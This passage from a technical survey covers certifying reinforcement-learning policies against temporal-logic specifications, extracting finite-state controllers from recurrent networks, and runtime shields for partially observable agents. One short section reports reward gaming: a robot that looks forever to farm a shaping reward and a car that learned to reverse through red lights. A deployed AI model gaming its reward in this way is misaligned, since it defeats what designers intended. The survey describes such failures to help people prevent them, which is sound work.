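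Le and colleagues show why the reward needs memory with the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that visits once and then stays home forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never leaves home, because a single trip doesn't affect an infinite average. A machine that counts visits can instead give a reward of 1 at each step while the count is exactly one. The translation preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are, and Le and colleagues give a learning algorithm that converges to the best satisfaction probability. Yang and colleagues' theorem still applies, so the algorithm can't determine when it is close to that probability.

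*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger result without using rewards. At stage k, its algorithm assumes that every transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ, and it collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of optimal if that assumption holds. Eventually the assumption becomes true and the tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best. With probability one, the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage.

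Nobody can tell from the samples when that stage has arrived. Palasamudram and colleagues calculate a minimum size for the gap, but for a model with three states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, it is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, a tolerance the algorithm reaches at stage 58. In practice, policies reached their final quality much sooner, at a median of stage 2 across nine standard benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, the proven bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16. A designer may therefore have an optimal policy long before having a useful certificate for it.

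Chang and Bansal show that an agent can also learn reachability without estimating transition probabilities. They use ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, but without a discount factor. The method converges if the agent can't avoid a final state forever. Otherwise, an estimate that is too high can persist, because an action that leaves the agent where it is has the same value as the state itself. The crossing model doesn't meet this condition, because the robot can keep looking forever. A program can merge each region where the agent can stay forever into a single state, but it has to identify these regions first. On a standard set of benchmarks, one version of the method needed far fewer samples than the best earlier method, though its guarantee also holds only in the limit.

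Other guarantees hold only for restricted kinds of formula. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, translate into rewards formulas whose truth doesn't depend on how a run begins, such as □◇depot. Their agent learns in one continuous run without resets, in environments where it can always get from any state to any other. This suits patrols but excludes the requirements that safety work usually starts with. An agent can't recover from a fatal collision, and the truth of □¬collision depends on how the run begins. The method could handle "eventually, always avoid collisions", but that formula allows any finite number of collisions.

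For finite runs, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a reward at the end of a run that satisfies the formula, so the expected reward equals the satisfaction probability. After training, the method fixes the policies and runs them again to get confidence intervals for their satisfaction probabilities. These intervals provide a guarantee from a finite number of samples, but only about how well the trained policies do, not whether better ones exist. They also require many runs when failures are rare, as in the earlier calculation for testing.

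Nearly all these results assume that the agent fully observes the state. If it doesn't, then even with an exactly learned model, it is undecidable whether any policy satisfies the specification with more than a given probability.

### Mistakes in rewards and mistakes in formulas

An agent may find a way to collect reward that the designer didn't intend. Suppose the designer of the crossing robot adds a reward of 0.1 for every "clear" reading to encourage it to look. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that looks forever at a clear crossing collects 0.09 ÷ 0.05 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 it would get for crossing, so it never crosses. Abel and colleagues mention a method from 1999 for adding such hints without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state a score, then adds reward when the score rises and subtracts it when the score falls, so the agent gains nothing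 by going round in circles.

The same kind of failure occurred in a trained agent when Li and colleagues' car learned to reverse through red lights. A temporal-logic formula over the same camera labels would have had the same loophole, because the fault was in the labels.

Even a reward that looks reasonable can favour behaviour slightly different from what the designer wants. Abel and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a goal worth 1 and a fire worth −1, where the agent slips sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. They accepted only two very cautious policies, which never steer towards a neighbouring cell if a slip could then carry the agent into the fire. An agent trained with the usual reward came close to these policies but didn't fully match them. An agent trained with a reward calculated from the two policies quickly learned one of them.

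Formulas fail in other ways. "Whenever the robot is on the road, it eventually reaches the far side" holds vacuously for a robot that never enters the road. Similarly, □¬collision is incomplete because a robot that stays at home satisfies it. A formula can also be impossible to satisfy. If a robot must visit the depot infinitely often and eventually stay at a charger somewhere else, every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero, so that probability gives a planner no basis for choosing among policies.

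A formula that differs slightly from what its designer meant can be useless. A designer who wants to say "don't cross before the road is clear" might write "¬cross until clear". Whatever the robot does, this formula holds if the road is clear at the start and fails if it is occupied, because "until" requires the second condition to become true eventually and the crossing never changes. Every policy therefore satisfies the formula with probability exactly 0.8, the probability that the road starts clear, and this includes a policy that drives straight onto the road. Adding "or never cross" fixes the problem, because the formula then holds at an occupied crossing exactly when the robot stays off the road.

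Before the robot moves, a program can catch many of these errors by checking whether a formula holds for every policy, for no policy or for a robot that does nothing. A designer can run similar checks on a reward by examining the policy that maximises it, but the score itself is less informative. With C = 10, a robot that gets across in 72 per cent of attempts and collides in 2 per cent scores 0.52, the same as a robot that gets across in 52 per cent and never collides. Their probabilities of satisfying □¬collision differ, at 0.98 and 1.

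A scraped bumper and a fatal crash both violate □¬collision, and the pass-or-fail formula does not distinguish between them. Once the robot has scraped its bumper, no later action can satisfy the formula, so maximising the probability of satisfying it no longer favours actions that avoid further collisions. A reward that penalises each collision according to its severity still favours those actions.

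### Using a reward and a formula together

Designers can combine the two, usually by maximising a reward while requiring a minimum satisfaction probability, as Kalagarla and colleagues do for finite tasks. Their method searches for the exchange rate, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. At the crossing, this would mean raising C until the collision probability fell below 0.005. The probability drops from 0.02 to 0.002 as C passes 4, and jumps like this are why such methods often need to mix policies to meet a limit exactly.

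Kazemi and colleagues instead give the formula strict priority over the reward. Their agent first maximises the satisfaction probability and then, among the policies that achieve the maximum, maximises a long-run average reward. In their setting a formula can be satisfied with probability either one or zero, so if it is satisfiable, the agent can usually choose among many policies by their reward. The same priority would be a poor choice for □¬collision at the crossing. Only robots that never cross achieve the maximum probability of one, so the robot would never cross, however large the reward for getting across.

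The reward can also push the agent towards the weakest behaviour that the formula allows. Suppose a robot must visit the depot infinitely often. Each visit takes 10 steps, which earn nothing, and all remaining steps earn 1 each. Visiting every 100 steps gives an average reward of 0.9, and visiting every 1,000 steps gives 0.99. If the robot doubles the gap after each visit, its average reward approaches 1 and it still satisfies the formula with probability one, even though the gaps grow without limit. A designer who wants regular visits has to write the longest acceptable gap into the formula. If that gap is 100 steps, measured from the start of one visit to the start of the next, the best average reward is 0.9.

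## Checking a neural policy after it has been trained

The learning methods in the last section mostly assume that the agent sees the full state. When it doesn't, its policy needs memory, and designers often use a recurrent neural network for this. Such a network can learn good behaviour in models too large for most planners, but designers usually can't calculate the exact probability that it satisfies the specification. One way around this is to build a small finite-state controller that imitates the trained network, and then certify the controller.

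### Estimating a probability and calculating it

A recurrent network has a memory, a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. This list is called the network's hidden state, and it is not the state of the world. At each step, the network uses the latest observation to update the list, then calculates the probability of each action from the updated list. Training adjusts these calculations, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance what the agent should remember.

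The resulting memory often resembles a belief. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts (2022) trained networks to estimate the value of each action. Their hidden states became increasingly correlated with the belief about the variables that matter for choosing actions, and less informative about the others. This happens even though the network is never given the model's probabilities, but nothing ensures that the learned belief is accurate.

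A program can calculate the exact probability that a finite-state controller satisfies its specification, because the controller has few memory nodes. A network's memory has far too many possible values for any program to list. If it consists of 32 numbers of 32 bits each, for example, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values. Designers therefore simulate the network many times and count how often it succeeds.

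Suppose a network at the crossing behaves exactly like the counter that waits for a lead of two, so its true collision probability is 0.0024. If it never collides in 512 simulated attempts, the textbook formula for a confidence interval gives a range from zero to zero, which excludes the true probability. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many simulation tools use formulas like this one, whose intervals miss the true value more often than they should. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level. Here, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.0072, past the limit of 0.005. For the counter, the linear equations solved earlier give the exact probability without simulation.

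Greater precision takes many more runs. A simple rule that works for any probability requires ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) runs to get within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, an error of 0.01 takes about 18,400 runs and an error of 0.001 takes 1.8 million. Simulation also can't determine whether a formula such as □◇depot holds, because every simulated run has to stop.

### Extract, check and retrain

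Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined a network with exact checking, but people still had to design the controller's memory by hand. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, took the memory from the network as well. Their method works as follows:

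1. **Train.** A program finds a good policy for an agent that sees the state and simulates it. The network learns to predict that policy's actions from the observations alone.
2. **Extract.** A small additional network compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, which leaves at most 3ᴮ memory nodes. Simulated runs show which node follows which, and the network's outputs supply the action probabilities.
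3. **Combine.** The program builds the Markov chain of the controller and the POMDP.
4. **Check.** A model checker, a program that calculates satisfaction probabilities, solves the chain. If the result meets the specification, the controller has its certificate and the loop ends.
5. **Diagnose.** Otherwise, the program collects the pairs from which failure is too likely. These pairs are the counterexample. If the controller acts almost at random there, the network probably needs more training, so the program generates new runs starting from those states. If the controller acts decisively but still fails, the program allows it more memory nodes and extracts again.

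The five-state example from the first section, in which three states look "blue", illustrates the last step. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target with probability 1/3, below the required 0.9. Its choices aren't random, so more training data would not help. The program adds a second node, which is enough to meet the requirement.

The 2019 experiments included a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. On a 4 × 4 grid, the certified success probability was 0.82 for a policy without memory and 0.92 for one with four memory nodes, which took a minute to compute. The planner PRISM-POMDP reached 0.93 in 17 minutes but ran out of memory on a 5 × 5 grid. The largest problem Carr and colleagues solved in 2019 was a 30 × 30 grid with four million states. The robot's success probability was 0.95, and the computation took seven hours. The network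 had trained on data from a 10 × 10 grid, but the model checker evaluated its policy on the full 30 × 30 grid.

Extracting the memory automatically helped most on large problems. On a 25 × 25 grid, the expected cost of reaching the goal was 35 with 16 extracted nodes and 531 with 24 handmade ones. Carr, Jansen and Topcu describe their controllers as within 2 per cent of the optimum. That is about right for their smallest problems, but in a maze with 23 states the cost was 13.29, about 10 per cent above the 12.04 that a conventional solver achieved.

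The training data has a weakness because it comes from a policy that sees the state and so never needs to look. In the 2019 rock-sampling tests, the training runs never included checking a rock, and the resulting controllers collected less reward than a conventional solver's. At the crossing, the network would learn from examples of crossing and giving up, but none of looking.

### Lexpop

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a framework that trains a neural network by trial and error rather than by imitating a policy that observes the state. The network can therefore learn when gathering information is worthwhile.

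Training by trial and error takes very many simulated steps. Lexpop reads the POMDP with the model checker Storm, converts it into arrays of numbers, and simulates 256 copies at once. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm, gradually adjusts the network to favour actions that turned out better than expected. The 4,000 rounds of training take about 23 minutes on a laptop processor.

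The training reward differs from the task's objective. When the task is to reach a target, the agent gets 40 for arriving and no penalty for failing, because penalties usually made it too cautious. Training also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, although the tasks have no discounting. A factor of 0.99 changed the best solution significantly, and 0.999 made learning unstable. As the previous section explained, a discounted reward can favour the wrong policy. In Lexpop, this can lead to a poor controller but not a false certificate, because Storm evaluates the finished controller on the original task.

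After training, Lexpop records more than a million steps of the network's observations and actions, and builds a controller from them in one of two ways. The first uses an existing algorithm, Alergia, which arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges two histories when the network's choices after them are statistically indistinguishable. Each merged group becomes a memory node. If a network at the crossing keeps count of its readings, Alergia should merge the history "clear, occupied" with the empty history, since the count is zero after both. The number of nodes depends on the data, and the user can't easily control it.

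The second method, the self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network (SIG), trains another network to predict the original network's actions. The new network's only memory is which of a fixed number of nodes it is in. Sudden jumps between nodes provide no useful gradient for training, so the memory starts as a blend of several nodes and gradually sharpens towards a single one. After training, a program feeds in every combination of node and observation and records the probabilities of each action and each next node in a table, which serves as the controller. The user chooses the number of nodes directly, whereas in the method of Carr, Jansen and Topcu, ten rounded numbers already allow 59,049 nodes.

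Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a planner that explores beliefs and searches for controllers without learning. Each had about 30 minutes per problem. The table gives expected reward for the first four tasks and probability of success for the last three, and higher is better for both. The Lexpop figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

| Task | States | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Alergia controller, exact | SIG controller, exact |
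|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

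Lexpop's controllers beat SAYNT on the five largest problems, roughly matched it on the maze problem and did clearly worse on the rocks problem. On the largest models, SAYNT relied mainly on a memoryless policy that it found at the start and could not improve. The SIG controllers had only three memory nodes, so these tasks evidently need little memory. A controller that beats SAYNT may still not be good enough to use. The certified drone controller fails 42 per cent of the time, and the method gives no upper limit on how well the best policy could do.

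The controllers usually do slightly worse than the networks they imitate. In the maze, the drop in performance erased the network's lead over SAYNT. In the intercept task, the network's simulated success rate rounds to 1.00, while the SIG controller fails about once in 100 runs. If a designer needs a failure rate below 0.005, the network looks good enough but has no certificate, and the controller's exact failure rate is too high.

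### Training against the worst model

Lexpop also has a version for a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. It first trains a network on a few of them and extracts a controller. A program called PAYNT then finds the model in which that controller does worst. Lexpop adds this model to the training set, trains the network further and extracts a new controller, and repeats this cycle until time runs out. Once the training set contains several models, about 60 per cent of the simulators run the most recently added model. The controller's worst value over the whole set is a guaranteed bound on its performance in every model in the set.

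Lexpop's main competitor is rfPG, a planner that Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) presented in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. It also looks for the worst model, but improves the controller directly by following the slope of its value in that model. In one-hour tests on seven sets of models, rfPG did better on the two smallest, with 86 and 380 states, and Lexpop did better on the other five. On a drone problem with 3,200 possible models of up to 44,000 states, Lexpop guaranteed an average success probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for rfPG. The drone comparison favors Lexpop, however, because Hudák and colleagues had to limit rfPG to one memory node so that it could finish its first round.

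When Lexpop added random models instead of the worst model on the drone problem, training became unstable and the extracted controllers had much weaker guarantees. Extraction is also harder when one policy has to work for many models. On one obstacle-avoidance problem, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. A version of SIG with unrestricted memory matched the original network, so the small number of memory nodes had caused the gap.

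Probability intervals contain infinitely many models, so finding the worst one requires a different search. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) starts with one model inside the intervals, computes an approximate policy for it and trains a recurrent network to imitate that policy. The method then builds a controller by grouping the network's similar hidden states into memory nodes, and calculates the controller's exact worst-case cost over all the intervals. Next, it chooses a model that is bad for this controller and trains the network again. As with the verification step of Cubuktepe and colleagues, the resulting bound holds whether the probabilities stay fixed or change.

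On an aircraft problem with 13,552 states, each action cost 1 and each crash cost 100. The median guaranteed cost was 103.3 for the neural method of Galesloot and colleagues, compared with 116.0 for the method of Cubuktepe and colleagues, which optimises a controller of fixed size. Even an agent that saw the state could not guarantee less than 94.2. The neural method took about three hours of computing, compared with 19 minutes for the older one. The older method did better at intercepting another robot, a task that depends on gathering information. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the policies their network imitates may explain this, since they are computed on the assumption that the agent will see the state after its next move.

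Pessimistic training doesn't always help. With the same extraction method, it did better on the aircraft and intercept problems than training on a single model from the middle of the intervals, but slightly worse on the other two. The designer can still trust the reported cost in all four cases because it comes from the worst-case calculation, not the training.

### Which policy has the certificate

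All these certificates apply to the extracted controller in the given model or set of models. They don't apply to the network, as Carr and colleagues pointed out in 2019. The controller and the network can differ even if they behave identically on nearly every run.

Suppose a network at the crossing stores one number, initially zero. After each reading, it multiplies the number by 0.9, then adds 1 for "clear" or subtracts 1 for "occupied". It crosses if the number is above 1.8 and gives up if it is below −1.8. This is almost the same as a counter that waits until one kind of reading leads the other by two, and extraction could easily return that counter, with its certified collision probability of 0.0024. The two policies act identically in the 97 per cent of attempts that end within four readings. But after "clear, occupied, clear, occupied, clear, clear", the counter crosses, while the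 network looks again because its number is only 1.75.

The network's true collision probability is close to 0.0024, but 97 per cent agreement is not enough to prove it. That level of agreement does not rule out a collision on every remaining attempt at an occupied crossing, which would add 0.2 × 0.0324, or 0.0065. The proven bound would then be about 0.009, above the limit of 0.005. The simplest solution is to install the controller on the robot instead of the network.

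Some researchers try to check the network directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that most tools examine one decision at a time, for example whether sensor noise could make a network drive towards an obstacle. For a recurrent network, such a tool must also account for the network's memory. If the tool allows every memory value within some range, it may report failures for combinations of memory and sensor input that no real history could produce.

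*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proves that calculating exactly how much of the space of possible hidden states, which serve as the network's memory, leads to bad actions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The method therefore draws random hidden states, uses a trained classifier to discard those that real histories probably can't produce, and tests the network on the rest. On an 8 × 8 grid, about 13 per cent of the remaining hidden states led to a collision, compared with 21 per cent without the classifier. The method doesn't weight hidden states by how often they occur, so neither figure is the probability that a run ends in a collision. The stated error bound also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on random hidden states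 as on its test data.

Marzari and Marchesini object that extraction works only for small networks, because the number of rounded memory values grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. The objection applies to the method of Carr, Jansen and Topcu but less to Lexpop, which uses only the record of observations and actions and never rounds the original network's memory. Lexpop could therefore in principle imitate a Transformer, an architecture that reads the whole history at once and that current verification tools handle poorly. Hudák and colleagues tested Lexpop only on recurrent networks.

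The need for a complete model is harder to avoid. A simulator is enough to train a network, but Storm needs every transition and observation probability to certify the controller. The controller's table also needs an entry for each combination of memory node and observation. Lexpop handled 158,000 possible observations in the evade task, but a robot that acts on raw camera images has far too many to list. Its designer would first have to reduce the images to a limited set of detections and model how often each detection is wrong.

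## Shields that filter a learned policy's actions

A designer who can't certify a trained network, or extract a good enough controller from it, can still restrict what the network does. A shield is a runtime filter that blocks any action it cannot verify as safe enough. Some shields give the network a list of permitted actions to choose from. Others check the action it proposes and replace it if necessary. In both cases, the safety proof is about the shield, so it holds for any network whose actions the shield filters, including one that has just started training.

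Suppose a shield at the crossing lets the robot cross only when its belief in "clear" is at least 0.995, and otherwise makes it look. "Clear" readings must then outnumber "occupied" readings by two before the robot can cross. Even an untrained network that always tries to cross collides with probability 0.2 × 1/81, or about 0.0025, and it gets across whenever the crossing is clear. In about 20 per cent of attempts, the crossing is occupied and the robot keeps looking forever.

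This shield relies on the sensor's error rate. If the false "clear" rate is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same robot collides with probability 0.037, about seven times the limit of 0.005. A shield can avoid this problem by ignoring the probabilities or by allowing for a range of error rates.

### A shield that needs only the graph

The shield of Carr and colleagues tracks only the belief support, not the probabilities. Before training, a program computes the winning region, the set of all belief supports from which some policy reaches the goal with probability one and never enters a bad state. The shield then permits an action only if every support that could follow it is also in the winning region. A shield that only avoided bad states could leave the agent safe but unable to reach its goal.

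The winning region, like the belief support, depends only on the model's graph of possible transitions and observations. If the task is only to avoid bad states, the designer's graph can include transitions that never happen, as long as it doesn't omit any that do. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the graph must be exactly right, because a transition that exists only in the model might be the only route to the goal.

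The shield can't make the agent head for the goal. An agent that keeps trying every permitted action will reach it with probability one, but the guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping from a faster robot. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, and counted the episodes in which an agent entered a bad state. In two of the settings, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

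| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, the agents violated the specification in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. A shielded agent never learns what the blocked actions lead to, so it has no reason to avoid them once the shield is gone. If the shield is instead phased out, the probability of applying it falls gradually from one to zero. The agent then occasionally takes a bad action and receives the penalty while the shield still blocks most of the others. Phasing out the shield worked much better, but a few violations remained, and without the shield there is no guarantee that the agent will satisfy the specification.

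Shielded agents also learned faster on most tasks. In the maze, an unshielded agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it soon received a reward to learn from. In the escape task, the shield made little difference. It mostly blocked moves with a very low probability of collision, and a shielded agent acting at random reached the exit only 8 per cent of the time.

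Giving the agent the belief support as an extra input, without a shield, also helped it learn, but did not make it safe. The support describes where the agent might be now and not what an action could lead to.

### Building a shield in pieces

The number of belief supports can grow exponentially with model size, so large models need another approach. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the model into pieces, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and compute a separate shield for each. Each piece also includes the states the agent could enter by leaving it in one step. At runtime, each shield uses the part of the belief support that lies in its own piece, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields permit.

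This keeps the agent out of bad states because every state it could enter next belongs to at least one piece, and that piece's shield checks it. The proof does not guarantee that there is an action every shield allows. As an earlier section showed, an agent may have a safe action in each of two states but none that is safe in both.

On a maze with 101 states, the method reduced the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. It also produced shields for problems on which the older method exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). The paper describes these problems as two orders of magnitude larger, but the model sizes in its table show a smaller increase. In the robot-interception task, for example, the largest model the older method could handle had 9,690 states, while the new method handled one with 49,235, about five times as many. The table gives no size for the largest escape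 problem because the program could not build the full model in time.

Agents using the combined shields never violated the specification. They reached the goal in 75 per cent of training runs, while agents using a single shield reached it in 90 per cent. After training, both groups reached it in 95 per cent of runs. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu chose the pieces by hand and suggest that a program could instead look for weakly connected parts of the graph.

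### Learning a camera's error rates

In the crossing example, a robot that tracks only the belief support never crosses. A belief-support shield may likewise block every action if a camera can confuse almost any two states, even very rarely. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) keep the probabilities but allow for errors in them. They assume that the designer knows exactly how actions change the state and has labelled data of a neural network's outputs in each true state.

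For each true state s and each output o, the program counts how often the network gave that output, then calculates a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability Z(o | s). For example, if the network labels 30 out of 300 images of an occupied crossing as "clear", the 95 per cent interval for the false "clear" rate is about 0.07 to 0.14.

The guarantee requires every interval to contain its true value. The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of missing, so if that sum is α, all the intervals are right with probability at least λ = 1 − α. The aircraft-taxiing benchmark has 16 states and 16 outputs, so it needs 256 intervals. For λ = 0.95, each interval can have only about a 0.0002 chance of missing, so the intervals are wide unless there is a lot of data.

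Each interval depends only on the network's behaviour in a given state, not on how often the agent visits that state, so the intervals remain valid if the agent switches to a different policy. They don't cover a change in the images themselves, such as weather absent from the data, or errors that repeat from one image to the next, such as those that fog causes at the crossing.

### Testing an action against every possible belief

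When error rates are given as intervals, one history of actions and outputs can lead to many beliefs. The shield stores the lowest and highest probability of each state, which define a set containing all of these beliefs. After each action and output, it applies the usual belief update to every belief in the set, using every probability of that output that the intervals allow, and records the new lowest and highest probability of each state.

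Calculating the exact set soon becomes impractical because the number of extreme cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use linear programming. The belief update multiplies unknown numbers and divides by the sum of the products, which linear programming can't handle directly. They replace each product with linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies, and they rescale the variables to avoid the division. The resulting set contains every belief that the possible error rates could produce, but it may also include some that they couldn't.

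The shield also needs a list of the actions that would be permitted in each state if the agent could observe that state. For each action, the shield calculates the lowest probability, over all beliefs in the set, that the agent is in a state where the list permits that action. It permits the action if this probability is at least a threshold β.

Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states that never change. The agent's belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it receives output o. The intervals are:

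| | Probability of o | Probability of the other output |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| State 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The two probabilities in each row must add up to one, which narrows the probability of o to between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new belief in state 1 is lowest when the old belief was lowest, o was as unlikely as possible in state 1, and o was as likely as possible in state 2:

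0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or 0.538.

The opposite choices give the highest value:

0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31, or 0.871.

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1. With β = 0.6, the interval shield blocks it, because the belief in state 1 could be as low as 0.538. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a single belief of 0.727 and allow the action. If the agent receives o again, the lowest possible belief rises to 0.671 and the interval shield allows the action too.

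### The two-layer guarantee

The guarantee combines confidence in the data with a probability of staying safe. Suppose the agent starts in a set of safe states, and any action on the list for its true state keeps it in that set with probability at least γ. With probability at least λ over the labelled data, the agent then stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(β × γ)ᴴ.

At each step, the chosen action is on the list for the true state with probability at least β, and such an action keeps the agent safe with probability at least γ. Multiplying these probabilities over H steps gives the bound.

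The bound falls quickly as H grows. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, it is 0.36. The designer would need a β of about 0.9995 to guarantee a 0.99 probability of staying safe for 20 steps. The theorem also assumes that the agent always has a permitted action, so it doesn't cover what happens after the shield blocks every action.

### Results on four benchmarks

In the taxiing benchmark, a camera-guided aircraft must stay close to a runway's centre line and point roughly along it for 20 steps. The model divides the aircraft's sideways position into five ranges and its heading into three, and adds one state for failure. The error rates come from data on a real taxiing network.

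The other benchmarks are a maze with 50 states but only three possible observations, a cart that must balance a pole, and a rover that must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel. The listed actions keep the agent safe with certainty in all four models, so γ is 1.

Scarbro and Mangal trained a neural network for each task without a shield, then ran it 200 times behind each shield. If the shield blocked the network's choice, the agent took a random permitted action. A run counts as "failed" if the agent left the safe states and "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. The table gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs for each shield at the threshold that produced the fewest failures.

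| Benchmark | Set of beliefs | Single belief | Sampled beliefs | Latest observation only | Belief support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 25.5 / 21.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Maze | 5.5 / 80.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| Cart and pole | Too slow | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Rover | Too slow | 0 / 84 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 97.5 | Too large |

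On the taxiing task, using the set of beliefs instead of a single belief reduced failures from 35.5 to 25.5 per cent of runs but increased stuck runs from 15.5 to 21.5 per cent. However, this comparison used a threshold of β = 0.90 for the set and 0.95 for the single belief. With β = 0.95 for both, the failure rates were almost the same, at 34 per cent for the set and 35.5 for the single belief. With β = 0.90 for both, they were 25.5 and 36 per cent. A stricter threshold would not normally be expected to cause more failures, so the 25.5 per cent may be partly due to chance. The set's guarantee is also weaker at β = 0.90, where the bound is only 0.12, than at β = 0.95, where the bound is 0.36 but 34 per cent of runs failed.

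The bounds are far below the observed rates. With β = 0.95, 66 per cent of taxiing runs avoided failure, while the bound guaranteed 36 per cent. The bound assumes the lowest permitted probability at every step, but the agent is often more certain than that.

These runs drew their error rates at random from the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal also searched for fixed error rates that caused as many failures as possible. With those rates on the taxiing task, 27 per cent of runs failed and 34.5 per cent got stuck using the set of beliefs, compared with 37.5 per cent and 14 per cent using the single belief.

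For taxiing, the belief-support shield found no winning region, meaning no starting support from which it could assure safety, so it blocked almost every run from the first step. The theorem of Carr and colleagues applies only to agents that start in a winning region, so the 9 per cent of runs that failed don't contradict it. In the maze, the agent can infer little from three observations about which of 50 states it is in, and shields that ignored either the history or the probabilities got stuck in about 99 per cent of runs. For the cart and pole, a single observation nearly identifies the state, and every shield that could run did well.

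Updating the set of beliefs takes much longer than updating a single belief. On the taxiing task, each decision took 83 milliseconds on average with the set and about 0.01 milliseconds with a single belief. Tracking 500 sampled beliefs took 21 milliseconds and also worked on the larger problems, but it has no guarantee because the sample can miss the worst belief.

### Comparison with conformal prediction sets

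Conformal prediction is another way to allow for a network's errors. It replaces the perception system's single estimate with a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 0.995. A shield can then block every action that would be unsafe in at least one of these states. The probability is an average over situations like those in the calibration data, so it may no longer hold if the agent's policy visits difficult states more often than they appear in that data.

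Scarbro and Mangal compared this method with theirs on the taxiing task, using simulated camera data that gave different error rates. At the highest confidence level, 12.5 per cent of runs with the conformal shield failed, 85.5 per cent got stuck and 2 per cent finished safely. With their set of beliefs, 32 per cent failed, 46 per cent got stuck and 22 per cent finished safely. When the conformal shield's confidence was lowered to 0.95, no runs got stuck, but 75 per cent failed. The conformal shield uses neither the history nor the differences in probability within its set, which may explain why it did poorly at both settings. The experiment did not test what happens when a change of policy makes the stated confidence wrong.

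### Safety bought by inaction

A shield can reduce failures just by stopping the agent, and the failure rate alone doesn't show how often this happens. On the taxiing task with β = 0.90, switching from a single belief to the set of beliefs avoided 10.5 failures per 100 runs but caused 20.5 more runs to get stuck, about two for each failure avoided. Switching from the set of beliefs to the belief-support shield would avoid another 16.5 failures but cause 69.5 more runs to get stuck, about four for each failure avoided, and no runs would finish safely.

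Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a stuck agent can do. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait for help, so avoiding one failure may justify a few extra stuck runs. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a stuck run might end in an accident that the benchmark would not count as a failure.

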